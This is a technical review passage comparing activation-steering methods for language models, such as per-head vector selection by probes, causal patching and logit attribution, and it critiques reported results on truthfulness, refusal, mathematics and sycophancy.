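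The hyperparameter search slightly favoured IDEEA. For every setting of ITI, it tested IDEEA with five different numbers of clusters. It also limited α to 6 for both methods, well below the 15 used in the 2023 experiment. ITI performed best at this limit in three of the six models, so a higher α might have improved its results.

In Llama 2 7B, min-perp reduced refusals from 36.5% of answers to 8.1%, and ITI reduced them to 30.6%. ITI's score fell because other uninformative answers rose from under 1% to about 14%. Wang and colleagues argue that a single direction tends to push a model towards refusing to answer, while several directions avoid this, but that explanation doesn't fit this model well.

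The better selection rule varied across three other tasks with Llama 3 8B. The model successfully turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones in 12.0% of cases without steering, 36.6% with ITI, 45.6% with contrastive activation addition and 50.6% with min-perp. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the share of safe replies rose from 74.0% to 79.1% with ITI and 84.7% with nearest-cluster, but min-perp did no better than ITI. In a game about dividing money, nearest-cluster moved the model's choices towards four social traits slightly more than ITI did, and min-perp slightly less.

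Two ablations still select directions by input but put fewer constraints on how they are built. The first drops the pairing and connects the nearest false centroid to the nearest true one, which lowered the average TruthfulQA score by 3.3 points compared with nearest-cluster. The second also lets the number of clusters vary by head and between true and false answers. It averaged 66.1%, about the same as ITI. Choosing a vector by input is therefore not enough to beat a fixed one, and the candidate vectors also have to be good. Neither ablation picks at random from IDEEA's own vectors, a test that would show how much the selection itself contributes.

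IDEEA generates no extra tokens. With 96 heads and six clusters, nearest-cluster compares outputs with 1,152 centroids per token. This takes about 150,000 multiplications, a negligible number compared with the billions that a 7-billion-parameter model performs. Recording the activations takes about five minutes on a GPU, and the rest of the preparation takes up to half an hour on a CPU for each number of clusters.

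### Why a fixed bias cannot replace them

ITI's head vectors merge into one constant vector per layer, which a model can store as a bias. FASB's head vectors also merge into one vector per layer, r Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾θ⁽ʰ⁾, but r depends on the answer so far, so a constant bias can't replace it. Because all heads share the same r, FASB is equivalent to adding a fixed residual-stream vector in each steered layer and adjusting its strength while the model writes. The individual heads matter only for constructing that vector and computing r.

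With IDEEA, even the steering direction changes from token to token. If a layer has three selected heads with five vectors each, the sum of the chosen vectors can take 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 values. One could add the right sum directly to the residual stream, but choosing it requires the separate head outputs, which the output projection mixes together. IDEEA therefore depends on access to individual heads in a way that FASB does not.

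### Conditioning in the residual stream

Other methods make the same kinds of adjustment without using heads. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes CAST, which checks a condition once, on the prompt, and then steers either every generated token or none. This suits refusal, because harmful requests are often recognisable before the model replies, but suits truthfulness less well. In FASB's comparison, CAST scored only 58.3%.

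Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make the decision for each token. In each steered layer, a logistic classifier h estimates how much the current activation x resembles examples of the unwanted behaviour. For a steering vector v, the activation becomes

x + h(x)αv

so a token that the classifier considers harmless hardly changes. This requires only about 8,200 operations per layer and token for a stream of 4,096 numbers. They report that it reduced toxic text with less loss of general ability than the same steering methods at a uniform strength.

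Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe the closest counterpart to IDEEA in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*. Their method clusters whole hidden states instead of head outputs and matches the clusters to keep the shifts between them short. Each input receives a weighted average of these shifts, with more weight on those that start from nearby clusters. They found that this steered more effectively than a single difference of means. *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly builds a vector for each input from clusters of activation differences, to improve reasoning.

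It is less clear how much adapting to the input helps outside attention heads. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) steered individual numbers inside the MLPs of Gemma 2 9B, shifting each in proportion to its current value, and averaged 84.0% on commonsense and mathematics questions. Replacing these shifts with a fixed vector lowered the average by 1.9 points, while choosing the numbers at random lowered it by 4.9, so where to steer mattered more in that experiment than adapting to the input.

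Neither the FASB paper nor the IDEEA paper applies the same conditioning rule to both head vectors and a residual-stream vector, which would directly test how much of the gain comes from conditioning and how much from steering heads. Cheng, Gan and colleagues do note that FASB could steer the outputs of whole layers, and Wang and colleagues call their selection step a drop-in upgrade for contrastive activation addition. The TruthfulQA averages in the IDEEA paper suggest that conditioning accounts for more of the gain than steering heads rather than the residual stream. With fixed vectors, steering heads scored 66.4% and steering the stream scored 66.1%, while IDEEA's input-dependent vectors added nearly nine points. Input-dependent vectors might help more at a single layer of the stream, since no earlier steering would have shifted the activations away from the clusters.

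## Generative causal mediation: choosing heads by patching

FASB and IDEEA change what ITI adds to each head, but they still choose heads by how well a classifier can detect the property in them. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that steering heads whose probes score near chance harms the model without producing the intended behaviour. That is a good reason to exclude those heads, but a weaker reason to steer the heads with the best probes, because a head can encode a property without influencing the model's output.

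This can happen in at least two ways. The head may write the information into directions of the residual stream that later layers hardly use, or many other heads may carry the same information, so that changing one head makes no difference. The probe is accurate in both cases because it uses only the head's output.

A head's probe accuracy can be almost unrelated to its influence. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) took the 256 heads with the best probes for each of several types of software vulnerability, switched them off one at a time and measured the effect. The correlation between a head's probe rank and its effect was between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head for each vulnerability ranked between 64th and 249th, about what a random ranking would produce. However, the comparison covers only heads with good probes, so these 256 may still have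 more influence than the rest.

The same problem affects directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions with the most influence on later layers. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with them improved substantially. Ordinary probes evidently rely in part on directions that have little influence on later layers.

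A third result is harder to interpret. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) chose heads by how well a difference of means separated the two classes, and these heads had no consistent advantage over random heads on 512 test problems. Reversing the vectors also did not consistently reverse their effect, so the vectors may not have steered the model's reasoning at all. In that case, no ranking of heads could have helped.

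Another way to choose heads is to change each one and see how the model's output changes. Todd and colleagues chose the heads for their function vectors this way, on tasks with short answers. *COMPASS* (2026) also looks for heads that change the model's answer when their output is altered. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to answers of about 128 tokens, where no single token shows whether the property is present.

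### Scoring a head by its effect on a whole answer

Generative causal mediation (GCM) starts from pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" The model first answers both. Its prose answer begins "Time is the unstoppable flow of events", and its verse answer begins "River without end, time flows silent through".

To score a head, GCM runs the verse prompt and stores the head's output, a_verse. It then runs the prose prompt, replaces the head's output with a_verse and leaves every other head to compute its output as usual. This replacement is activation patching. The two prompts differ in only one word, so their tokens line up and each stored output has an obvious place to go. Finally, GCM computes how probable each of the two complete answers has become:

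IE = log p(verse answer | prose prompt, a ← a_verse) − log p(prose answer | prose prompt, a ← a_verse)

IE stands for indirect effect, the part of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through this one head. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. GCM averages the score over all prompt pairs and keeps the highest-scoring heads. Both answers already exist, so this step doesn't require generating new text or using a judge.

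In an invented example, the log-probabilities without patching are −210 for the verse answer and −60 for the prose answer, a difference of −150. Patching head A changes them to −190 and −65, a difference of −125, while patching head B changes them to −205 and −58, a difference of −147. Head A therefore ranks higher, because patching it shifts the difference 25 units towards verse, compared with 3 for head B. The prose answer is still far more probable in both cases, since one head rarely changes the style of an answer by itself. The printed formula doesn't subtract the unpatched difference, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that difference is the same for every head.

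Patching is closely related to steering, because replacing a_prose with a_verse is the same as adding this pair's difference, a_verse − a_prose, at a strength of 1. A head's IE therefore measures the effect of steering that head alone at this strength. This makes it a much more direct guide to which heads to steer than a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show how several heads act together or what a vector ten times as long would do.

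### Attribution patching and knockouts

Activation patching is slow because every head needs its own run for every prompt pair. For a model with 1,024 heads and 50 pairs, that makes 51,200 patched runs, each of which has to score two answers. Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once from a gradient:

ÎE = ∇ₐ[log p(verse answer) − log p(prose answer)] · (a_verse − a_prose)

The gradient gives the rate at which the difference in log-probability changes as the head's output starts to move from a_prose. Multiplying it by the full change in output assumes that this rate stays constant. According to *AtP** (2024), estimating the effects of all components takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass per prompt pair, or 150 passes for 50 pairs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the last bracket in reverse, as a_prose − a_verse, which would rank the most useful heads last. This is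 probably a misprint, since attribution patching worked about as well as activation patching in their experiments.

The rate is not constant, and the resulting error can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. In an example from that paper, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to this kind of curvature and corrects for it with one further gradient-like computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that the components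 with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another. One can therefore patch those few exactly and estimate the rest.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take a more favourable view, citing earlier work in which the estimate correlates strongly with the exact effect except in the first and last layers. For choosing heads, the estimate only has to rank roughly the right ones near the top, so it doesn't have to be accurate.

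The third variant, the head knockout, replaces the head's output with zeros:

IE₀ = log p(verse answer | prose prompt, a ← 0) − log p(prose answer | prose prompt, a ← 0)

Knockouts need both answers but no stored activations from the verse prompt. A head gets a high score if removing it hurts the prose answer more than the verse answer. This identifies heads that the model needs for prose, but those heads may not be able to push it towards verse. A knockout sets the head's output to zero, a value the head may never normally produce, so it can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to style.

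### Testing five ways of choosing heads

The experiment compared these three rankings with ITI's ranking and with random selection on three tasks. In the verse task, steering should make the model reply with a poem when the prompt asks for prose. In the refusal task, it should make the model decline harmless requests, using prompt pairs such as instructions to plant a bomb and instructions to plant a flower. In the sycophancy task, the user shares a haiku, says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. Steering should make the model more critical when the user loves the poem. Each task had 50 prompt pairs, and the models were Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B.

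Sankaranarayanan and colleagues combined each selection with three ways of steering:

- Difference of means, added to each selected head's output.
- Mean steering, which overwrites the head's output with a multiple of its average over the target prompts.
- ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which trains an edit for each head to make the model give the target answer to the original prompt.

They computed a separate vector for each token position in the prompt and applied it at that position. Unlike ITI's vectors, these therefore affect the answer only through the model's attention to the steered prompt.

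The experiments covered 12 fractions of heads (each percentage from 1 to 10, then 50% and 100%) at ten steering strengths from 1 to 10. With five head selections, three steering methods, three tasks and three models, this comes to 16,200 settings, each tested on 50 prompts.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it got the top score for showing the target behaviour, fluency and relevance to the prompt, so strong steering that produced broken text did not count. The judge agreed with a human in 82 to 95% of cases, depending on the question.

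### What the averages measure

Averaged over all settings, the success rate was 40% for both activation and attribution patching, 34% for ITI's ranking, 27% for random heads and 26% for knockouts. These averages include settings that barely change the model and settings that ruin its text, so they don't show the success rates at sensible settings. Ten of the 12 fractions of heads are 10% or less, so the averages mostly favor methods that work with few heads.

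Patching is good at finding such heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered Qwen towards refusal with the difference of means, using 5% of the heads and a strength of 6. The success rate was 90% when they chose the heads by activation patching, 66% by attribution patching, 40% by ITI's ranking and 12% at random. Across the tasks and models, GCM could reach a success rate of at least 80% with no more than 5% of the heads, except for refusal in SOLAR.

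The best settings show a different pattern from the averages. The last four columns below show each selection's highest success rate in the published difference-of-means grids, using at most 10% of the heads. The last row shows the best result from steering every head. All values are percentages.

| Selection | Average, all settings | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, verse | SOLAR, refusal | SOLAR, verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
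| Activation patching | 40 | 90 | 82 | 64 | 96 |
| Attribution patching | 40 | 94 | 80 | 62 | 92 |
| ITI's ranking | 34 | 58 | 44 | 52 | 64 |
| Random heads | 27 | 94 | 98 | 50 | 64 |
| Knockouts | 26 | 92 | 96 | 44 | 92 |
| Every head | – | 94 | 100 | 90 | 98 |

Knockouts have the lowest average, but their best settings match those of patching except on refusal in SOLAR, though they mostly need more heads. Random heads did as well as patched ones or better in Qwen, but not in SOLAR. Some of this is luck, because each maximum is the best of 100 settings, tested on only 50 prompts. For verse in Qwen at a strength of 10, random selection succeeded on none of the prompts with 5% of the heads and on 98% with 6%, so the result depends heavily on which heads are drawn. Several draws at each percentage would give a much better baseline.

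Steering every head matched or beat all the smaller selections in these four columns, although its maximum comes from only ten settings. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that steering all heads gives equivalent control on some models and tasks. Its main drawback in these grids is its sensitivity to steering strength. For refusal in Qwen, doubling the strength from 1 to 2 when steering all heads cut the success rate from 94% to 6%. With the top 5% of heads from activation patching, doubling it from 5 to 10 cut the rate only from 80% to 58%. Selecting heads may therefore make steering easier to tune without improving the best result.

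### How strong is the case against ITI's ranking?

ITI's ranking did worse than patching on average and had much lower peaks in the table. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁴³ exaggerates the evidence. The test assumes that 3,240 pairs of settings are independent, but they come from only 27 combinations of model, task and way of steering, and neighbouring settings share prompts and often many heads.

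Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call knockouts significantly worse than both baselines, but they used a one-sided test of whether knockouts were better. The lack of evidence that knockouts were better isn't evidence that they were worse. In an earlier workshop abstract, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues had claimed that all three variants consistently beat the baselines.

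The probes were also at a disadvantage. If each of the 50 pairs supplies two examples, a 4:1 split leaves only 20 for measuring a probe's accuracy, compared with more than a thousand in the original ITI experiment, so accuracy can change only in steps of five percentage points. A finished poem is easy to tell from a paragraph of prose, so many heads probably tied near 100%, and the ranking among them would have been close to arbitrary. The probes also read the head outputs at the last token of the answer, whereas patching measures a head's effect in the prompt, where the steering later happens.

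The experiment is good evidence that patching chooses better heads than probes trained on 50 pairs do, but weaker evidence about probes in general. In the LoFiT experiments, which used a few hundred examples and trained the vectors, the heads chosen by ITI's probes did somewhat better on average than random heads.

ITI's ranking also did better in some combinations, particularly with mean steering. Its grid average for verse in Qwen was 45%, against 20% for activation patching. In SOLAR it led 33% to 13% on verse and 61% to 46% on sycophancy. But a higher average doesn't guarantee a higher peak. With mean steering, attribution patching reached 98% for verse in Qwen, using 7% of the heads at a strength of 9.

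The choice of heads mattered less when the intervention was trained. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made 18 comparisons for each way of steering, covering three models, three tasks and two baselines. At least one of the three GCM variants significantly outperformed the baseline in 94% of comparisons with the difference of means, 78% with mean steering and only 44% with ReFT, the trained method. This criterion favors GCM, but it applies equally to all three ways of steering. For verse in OLMo, ReFT averaged 43% on random heads and 33% on heads chosen by activation patching. This agrees with the results for LoFiT and REAL, where training could make up for much of a poor choice of heads.

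### Success on new prompts

All the results so far come from the same prompts used to compute the steering vectors and rank the heads. To test transfer, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the best GCM selections with the difference of means on 300 samples per task from other datasets. The success rate was 40 to 80% for refusal of harmless instructions, 20 to 80% for verse in reply to creative writing prompts, and 10 to 30% for sycophancy, depending on the model. Vectors tied to token positions may transfer badly to prompts with a different layout. The test doesn't compare GCM's heads with ITI's or random ones, so it doesn't show whether patching's advantage carries over to new prompts.

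The drop is largest for sycophancy, which had looked like the easiest task because steering a random 3% of Qwen's heads was enough for a 100% success rate on the original prompts. This may be because the prompt pairs differ only in whether the user loves or hates the haiku, and a sycophantic model will criticise a poem that the user hates. The vector can therefore succeed by making the model act as if the user disliked the poem, which leaves the model just as sycophantic. A vector for "the user dislikes this" would be of little use on the new prompts, where experts state an opinion and the model should be less ready to agree. Patching can't remove this off-target difference in the user's sentiment, because a head that carries the sentiment does cause the critical answer.

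Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that steering every head succeeded because their targets, like most in the literature, are simple. They expect selection to matter more for concepts that a model represents weakly, for finer distinctions and for controlling several concepts at once. This is plausible, since vectors for different concepts are more likely to interfere if they are all added to every head, but the experiment includes no such target. They describe verse as the hardest of their three tasks to steer and as highly localised in a small set of heads. Steering every head still reached 100% on verse in Qwen and 98% in SOLAR, which suggests that localised concepts do not necessarily need localised steering.

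## COMPASS: steering eight heads towards correct answers in mathematics

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy estimate each head's influence from the model's weights instead of by patching, and use this ranking to steer models on mathematics problems. They keep ITI's formula, which changes the output a of each selected head to a + ασθ, but their θ separates problems the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. They select the heads whose vectors most favour the opening words of correct answers.

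They also ran ITI with the same θ and the same number of heads, eight. The two methods therefore differ almost only in which heads they steer, so comparing them is an unusually direct test of ITI's ranking of heads.

### Labels from the model's own answers

The model answers each training problem once, under a prompt that asks for the answer directly. Dutta and colleagues record every head's output at the last token of the prompt, then grade the answer. For each head, θ is the normalised difference between its mean output on problems the model answered correctly and its mean output on the others, and σ has the same meaning as in ITI.

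COMPASS used 800 correctly and 800 incorrectly answered problems for each of the two larger benchmarks, and 400 problems in total for the smallest. The method needs the right answer to each problem, but not worked solutions or examples of good reasoning.

### Scoring a head by the first token

Multiplying a head's vector by its slice of the output projection gives the vector that each unit of α adds to the residual stream:

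c = W_O σθ

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If c reached the end of the model unchanged, each unit of α would change the logits by W_U c.

The score also needs a definition of a desirable change. Let p₊ be the share of correct answers that begin with each token, and p₋ the same for wrong answers. The head's score is

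s = (p₊ − p₋) · W_U c

This is the average logit change for the first tokens of correct answers, minus the average change for the first tokens of wrong ones. In the published example, correct answers mostly began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, which starts a formula.

Suppose "To" opens 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while the dollar sign opens 10% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. All other openings are equally common in both. A head that raises the logit of "To" by 0.05 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.02 scores 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.028. If it raised both logits by 0.05, it would score zero, however accurate its probe was.

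Scoring the heads takes little compute because the vector u = W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋) is the same for all of them. Once u is computed, each head's score is the dot product of u and c, which requires no patched runs or gradients.

### Why the search stays in the last layers

The score does not account for what later layers do to c. This is a reasonable approximation in the last layer, where only one MLP and a final rescaling remain, but it gets worse in earlier layers. Dutta and colleagues therefore use the score to rank heads within a narrow band of layers, and choose the band separately.

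COMPASS adds up the positive scores in each layer. This total is close to zero through the first two thirds of the model and rises steeply over the last four to six layers. Every candidate band of layers ends at the last layer, and none starts before the point where the total reaches 35% of its peak and stays above that level. COMPASS tests each band at several strengths on 300 held-out problems and keeps the best combination of band and strength. It matches the total length of the added vectors across bands so that no band is steered more strongly than another. In the plotted search, the best band was the last layer alone in Llama-3.1-8B and the last two of 36 layers in Qwen3-4B.

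Earlier heads, such as those in the middle of the model, could still matter a great deal for mathematics through their effect on later layers, but the score doesn't measure that effect, and the search doesn't include those heads.

### Results on three benchmarks

GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, SVAMP contains one-step arithmetic problems with altered wording, and MATH-500 contains harder problems in seven subjects. Dutta and colleagues compared their method with ITI and with Fractional Reasoning, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*. Fractional Reasoning compares the model's activations under a prompt for step-by-step reasoning with those under a prompt for a direct answer, and adds the resulting direction to the hidden states of every layer.

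The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the average length of an answer in tokens, without steering and with COMPASS.

| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | ITI | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 93 → 143 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 48 → 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 345 → 515 |
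| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 68 → 138 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 22 → 68 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 250 → 404 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 65.4 | 88.0 | 67 → 140 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 85.6 | 79.3 | 3 → 51 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 347 → 366 |

COMPASS improved on the unsteered model in all nine cases. On GSM8K, the average gain in the table is 23 points, more than the 16 reported in the abstract. ITI lowered accuracy in eight of the nine cases, often badly. On MATH-500, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 23.6% with ITI.

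Those losses reflect the range of strengths searched as well as the choice of heads. Dutta and colleagues tried ITI only at values of α from 8 to 32. An α of zero leaves the model unchanged, so a search that included weak enough steering should have found a setting that scored close to the unsteered model. The heads with the best probes were evidently poor ones to steer at the strengths tested, but the table doesn't show whether weaker steering would have helped.

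Fractional Reasoning came close to COMPASS in Qwen3 and beat it on SVAMP in Gemma. The comparison puts Fractional Reasoning at some disadvantage by using only one answer at one strength. Liu and colleagues designed the method to produce many answers at different strengths and choose among them, for example by majority vote.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, scored 83.4% on GSM8K in Llama, 92.3% in Qwen3 and 96.1% in Gemma. COMPASS matched it in Llama and scored somewhat lower in the other two. Dutta and colleagues report that COMPASS's answers were 20 to 70% shorter. They didn't try a prompt that asks for brief working, which is an obvious and simpler way to get short derivations.

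The vectors also improved accuracy on new problems without refitting. Those found on GSM8K raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, from 60.4% to 71.1% in Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% in Qwen3. Those found on MATH raised Qwen3's accuracy on HARP, which draws on US mathematics competitions, from 35.4% to 49.1%. Llama's accuracy on HARP rose only from 21.5% to 22.7%, while its average answer doubled in length.

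### Random heads, random directions and reversed vectors

The unsteered scores are slightly lower in the ablations than in the table. Llama scores 40.8% instead of 42.4% on MATH-500, and 65.0% instead of 66.8% on GSM8K. The comparisons below use the ablations' unsteered scores as baselines.

On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% with the selected heads, 41.1% with eight random heads from the same layers and 39.7% with the selected heads pushed in a random direction, so both the heads and the direction seem to matter. But COMPASS gains least in this case, and the 3.9-point difference between selected and random heads is about 20 problems. The comparison also keeps α fixed, and the selection score is higher for heads with a longer c, so the random heads probably received a weaker push overall. Matching the total length, as in the search over layers, would have been fairer.

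On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell gradually as Dutta and colleagues steered fewer heads: 83.7% with eight, 81.9% with four, 80.4% with two and 75.1% with one. Steering one head gave more than half of the gain from steering all eight. It might give more at a higher α, since removing heads at a fixed α also reduces the total steering strength.

Reversing the vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 46.8% and Qwen3's on MATH-500 to 28.0%, both far below the unsteered scores. Dutta and colleagues conclude that θ points towards correctness. The reversal shows that the sign matters, but reversing a vector can worsen results even if the vector doesn't have the intended meaning. For example, when Gao and colleagues reversed their ITI vectors in the NormBank experiment, the original sign did better by 14.13 units of log-probability, although those vectors mostly promoted particular answer letters.

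### Logit attribution for conflicting instructions

Clearer evidence that logits are a good guide for choosing heads comes from a different task. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the system message and the user give conflicting instructions, such as to answer in English and in French. Models are supposed to follow the system message, but unsteered Llama-3.1-8B did so only about 8% of the time.

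V-Steer splits each head's contribution to the logit of the predicted first token into a part from the system's instruction and a part from the user's. For each prompt, it selects the heads where the user's part is larger. In those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. It does not add a steering vector.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message, averaged over the four published prompt conditions, and how often its output collapsed into repetition.

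| Heads steered | Followed the system message (%) | Collapsed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × activation | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| All heads | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| Random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| All except those selected by logit attribution | 9.8 | 0.38 |

Steering only the heads that logit attribution rejects did almost nothing, so the ranking included nearly all of the heads that mattered. A gradient-based ranking, which also counts a head's effects through later layers, was no better. Steering every head worked slightly better than steering only the selected ones. Zeng and colleagues stress that it caused 14 times as many collapses, but this was only about three answers in a thousand.

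This task suits the method because the first word of an answer usually reveals its language. Logit attribution on the first token should be less useful for a property such as sycophancy, which may not show until later in the answer.

### Correct reasoning, or just written working?

COMPASS may improve accuracy mostly by getting the model to write out derivations, rather than by using a representation of correctness. The unsteered model is given a prompt that discourages showing its working. Llama's is "Give me the answer directly", and Qwen3's forbids any working or explanation. Models sometimes write out a derivation anyway, and are then more likely to be right. The correct answers would therefore include more derivations than the wrong ones, and θ would capture this off-target difference. The score then selects the heads that most promote openings such as "To".

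The published examples fit this account. When asked how many ways six girls and two boys can sit in a row if the boys sit together, Qwen3 replied "Final answer: 864" without steering. With steering, it began "To solve this, treat the 2 boys as a single unit" and worked out 7! × 2! = 10,080, which is correct. Steering lengthened the answers in all nine cases in the table. Dutta and colleagues themselves say that steering makes the model start deriving an answer instead of stating one, though they also describe the method as finding where reasoning happens in the model.

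The gains from COMPASS are also largest where the direct prompt trails chain-of-thought prompting the most. For Gemma on GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting beat the direct prompt by 46.7 points, and COMPASS gained 38.6. For Llama on SVAMP, the figures were 4.0 and 4.7. Gemma on SVAMP is an exception, with a gap of 19.6 points and a gain of only 4.6.

The position of the heads supports the same conclusion. When only Llama's last layer is steered, the eight head vectors combine into one constant vector just before the final MLP. No attention head comes after this point, so the vector can affect the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model writes next. A vector that is the same for every problem can hardly contain the solution to any of them, so the extra correct answers must come from computation the model does while writing the longer text.

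A vector trained in the residual stream behaves much the same way. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one vector at a time by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer mostly raised the probability that an answer begins with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector favoured "Step" as the opening word and the effect was weaker, but without random sampling the added word did better than the vector. The prompts already asked for reasoning, so the opening word can matter even when the model isn't choosing between showing its working and giving only an answer.

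*Beyond the Opening* (2026) also found that reasoning models produced substantially longer reasoning on GSM8K problems when the first token of their answer was forced to be "Okay" or "Alright" rather than "To" or "First".

The opening word may explain only part of COMPASS's effect. Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector added between the attention and the MLP of Qwen's last layer, the same point at which COMPASS's head vectors enter Llama's stream. With this vector, Qwen averaged 38.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 29.4% with a vector added after the MLP and 14.3% without steering. Besides "To", the vector promoted words such as "calculations" and the line breaks that often precede a formula. COMPASS could likewise encourage the model to show its working throughout an answer, as well as at the start.

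If θ encoded how to reason correctly, similar vectors should help in other reasoning tasks. But *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* reports a comparison on 256 problems in which difference-of-means vectors improved five outcomes and worsened four. Steering all 22 available heads with probe directions improved three and worsened seven.

Two simple experiments would help to separate the explanations. One is to start the unsteered model's answer with "To", and the other is to apply COMPASS under a chain-of-thought prompt, where the model already shows its working. Dutta and colleagues report neither, and they don't compare their eight head vectors with a single residual-stream vector of the same total length in the same layer. The simplest vector to try is u itself, which directly favours the openings of correct answers and requires no recordings from any head.

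## Persona and sycophancy: heads compared with other places to steer

Two other 2026 studies do compare head vectors with residual-stream vectors. Izawa and colleagues steered personas such as "evil" and "humorous" at five places in one layer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered heads, MLPs or the residual stream to stop a model from abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it. Steering heads worked best in both studies, but the first kept much more of the setup the same across its comparisons than the second.

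### Finding the layer where a persona forms

For each of six personas, Izawa and colleagues used five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt is an instruction to adopt the persona, such as answering like a stand-up comedian, and the other is an instruction to do the opposite. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt. The persona's vector is the difference of means between the two sets of answers, averaged over all tokens in each answer.

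They computed this vector at the inputs and outputs of the attention and the MLP in every layer, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the persona's direction in the residual stream changes gradually through the early layers, turns sharply when layer 20 adds its attention output, and changes little after that. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the sharp turn comes at layer 14.

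A sharp turn could also reflect a general change in how the model represents text at that depth. Izawa and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with average activations from answers to 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no turn at layer 14, while Qwen showed a weaker version of the persona pattern.

They then steered the output of each attention and MLP block separately, at a strength of 2.5. Only steering the attention outputs at the layers already identified had a large effect, except that steering for "hallucination" in Qwen worked best at layer 19. Steering the MLP outputs had very little effect.

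### The head contribution score

The next step looks for the heads responsible within that layer. With δ⁽ʰ⁾ for head h's difference of means, the difference for the whole attention output is D = Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾δ⁽ʰ⁾. The head contribution score is the dot product of the head's own part with this total:

s⁽ʰ⁾ = (W_O⁽ʰ⁾δ⁽ʰ⁾) · D

The scores of all the heads in the layer add up to the squared length of D, so each score is the head's share of it. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Then D is (3, 2), its squared length is 13, and the scores are 11, 3 and −1. The first head accounts for most of D, and the third points slightly against it. Computing the scores doesn't require training a probe or doing the extra runs that patching needs.

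It also inherits any flaws in D. In the earlier two-head example, the head that carries the intended property contributes (2, 0, 0, 0) and scores 4, while the head that makes answers longer contributes (0, 0, 0, 3) and scores 9.

Three heads scored far above the rest in each model: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. (The published Llama numbering contains an error, since it includes both a head 0 and a head 32 in a layer of 32 heads.) For hallucination in Qwen, the top heads were 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19. The same heads ranked highest by cosine similarity, so their high scores aren't due only to large outputs.

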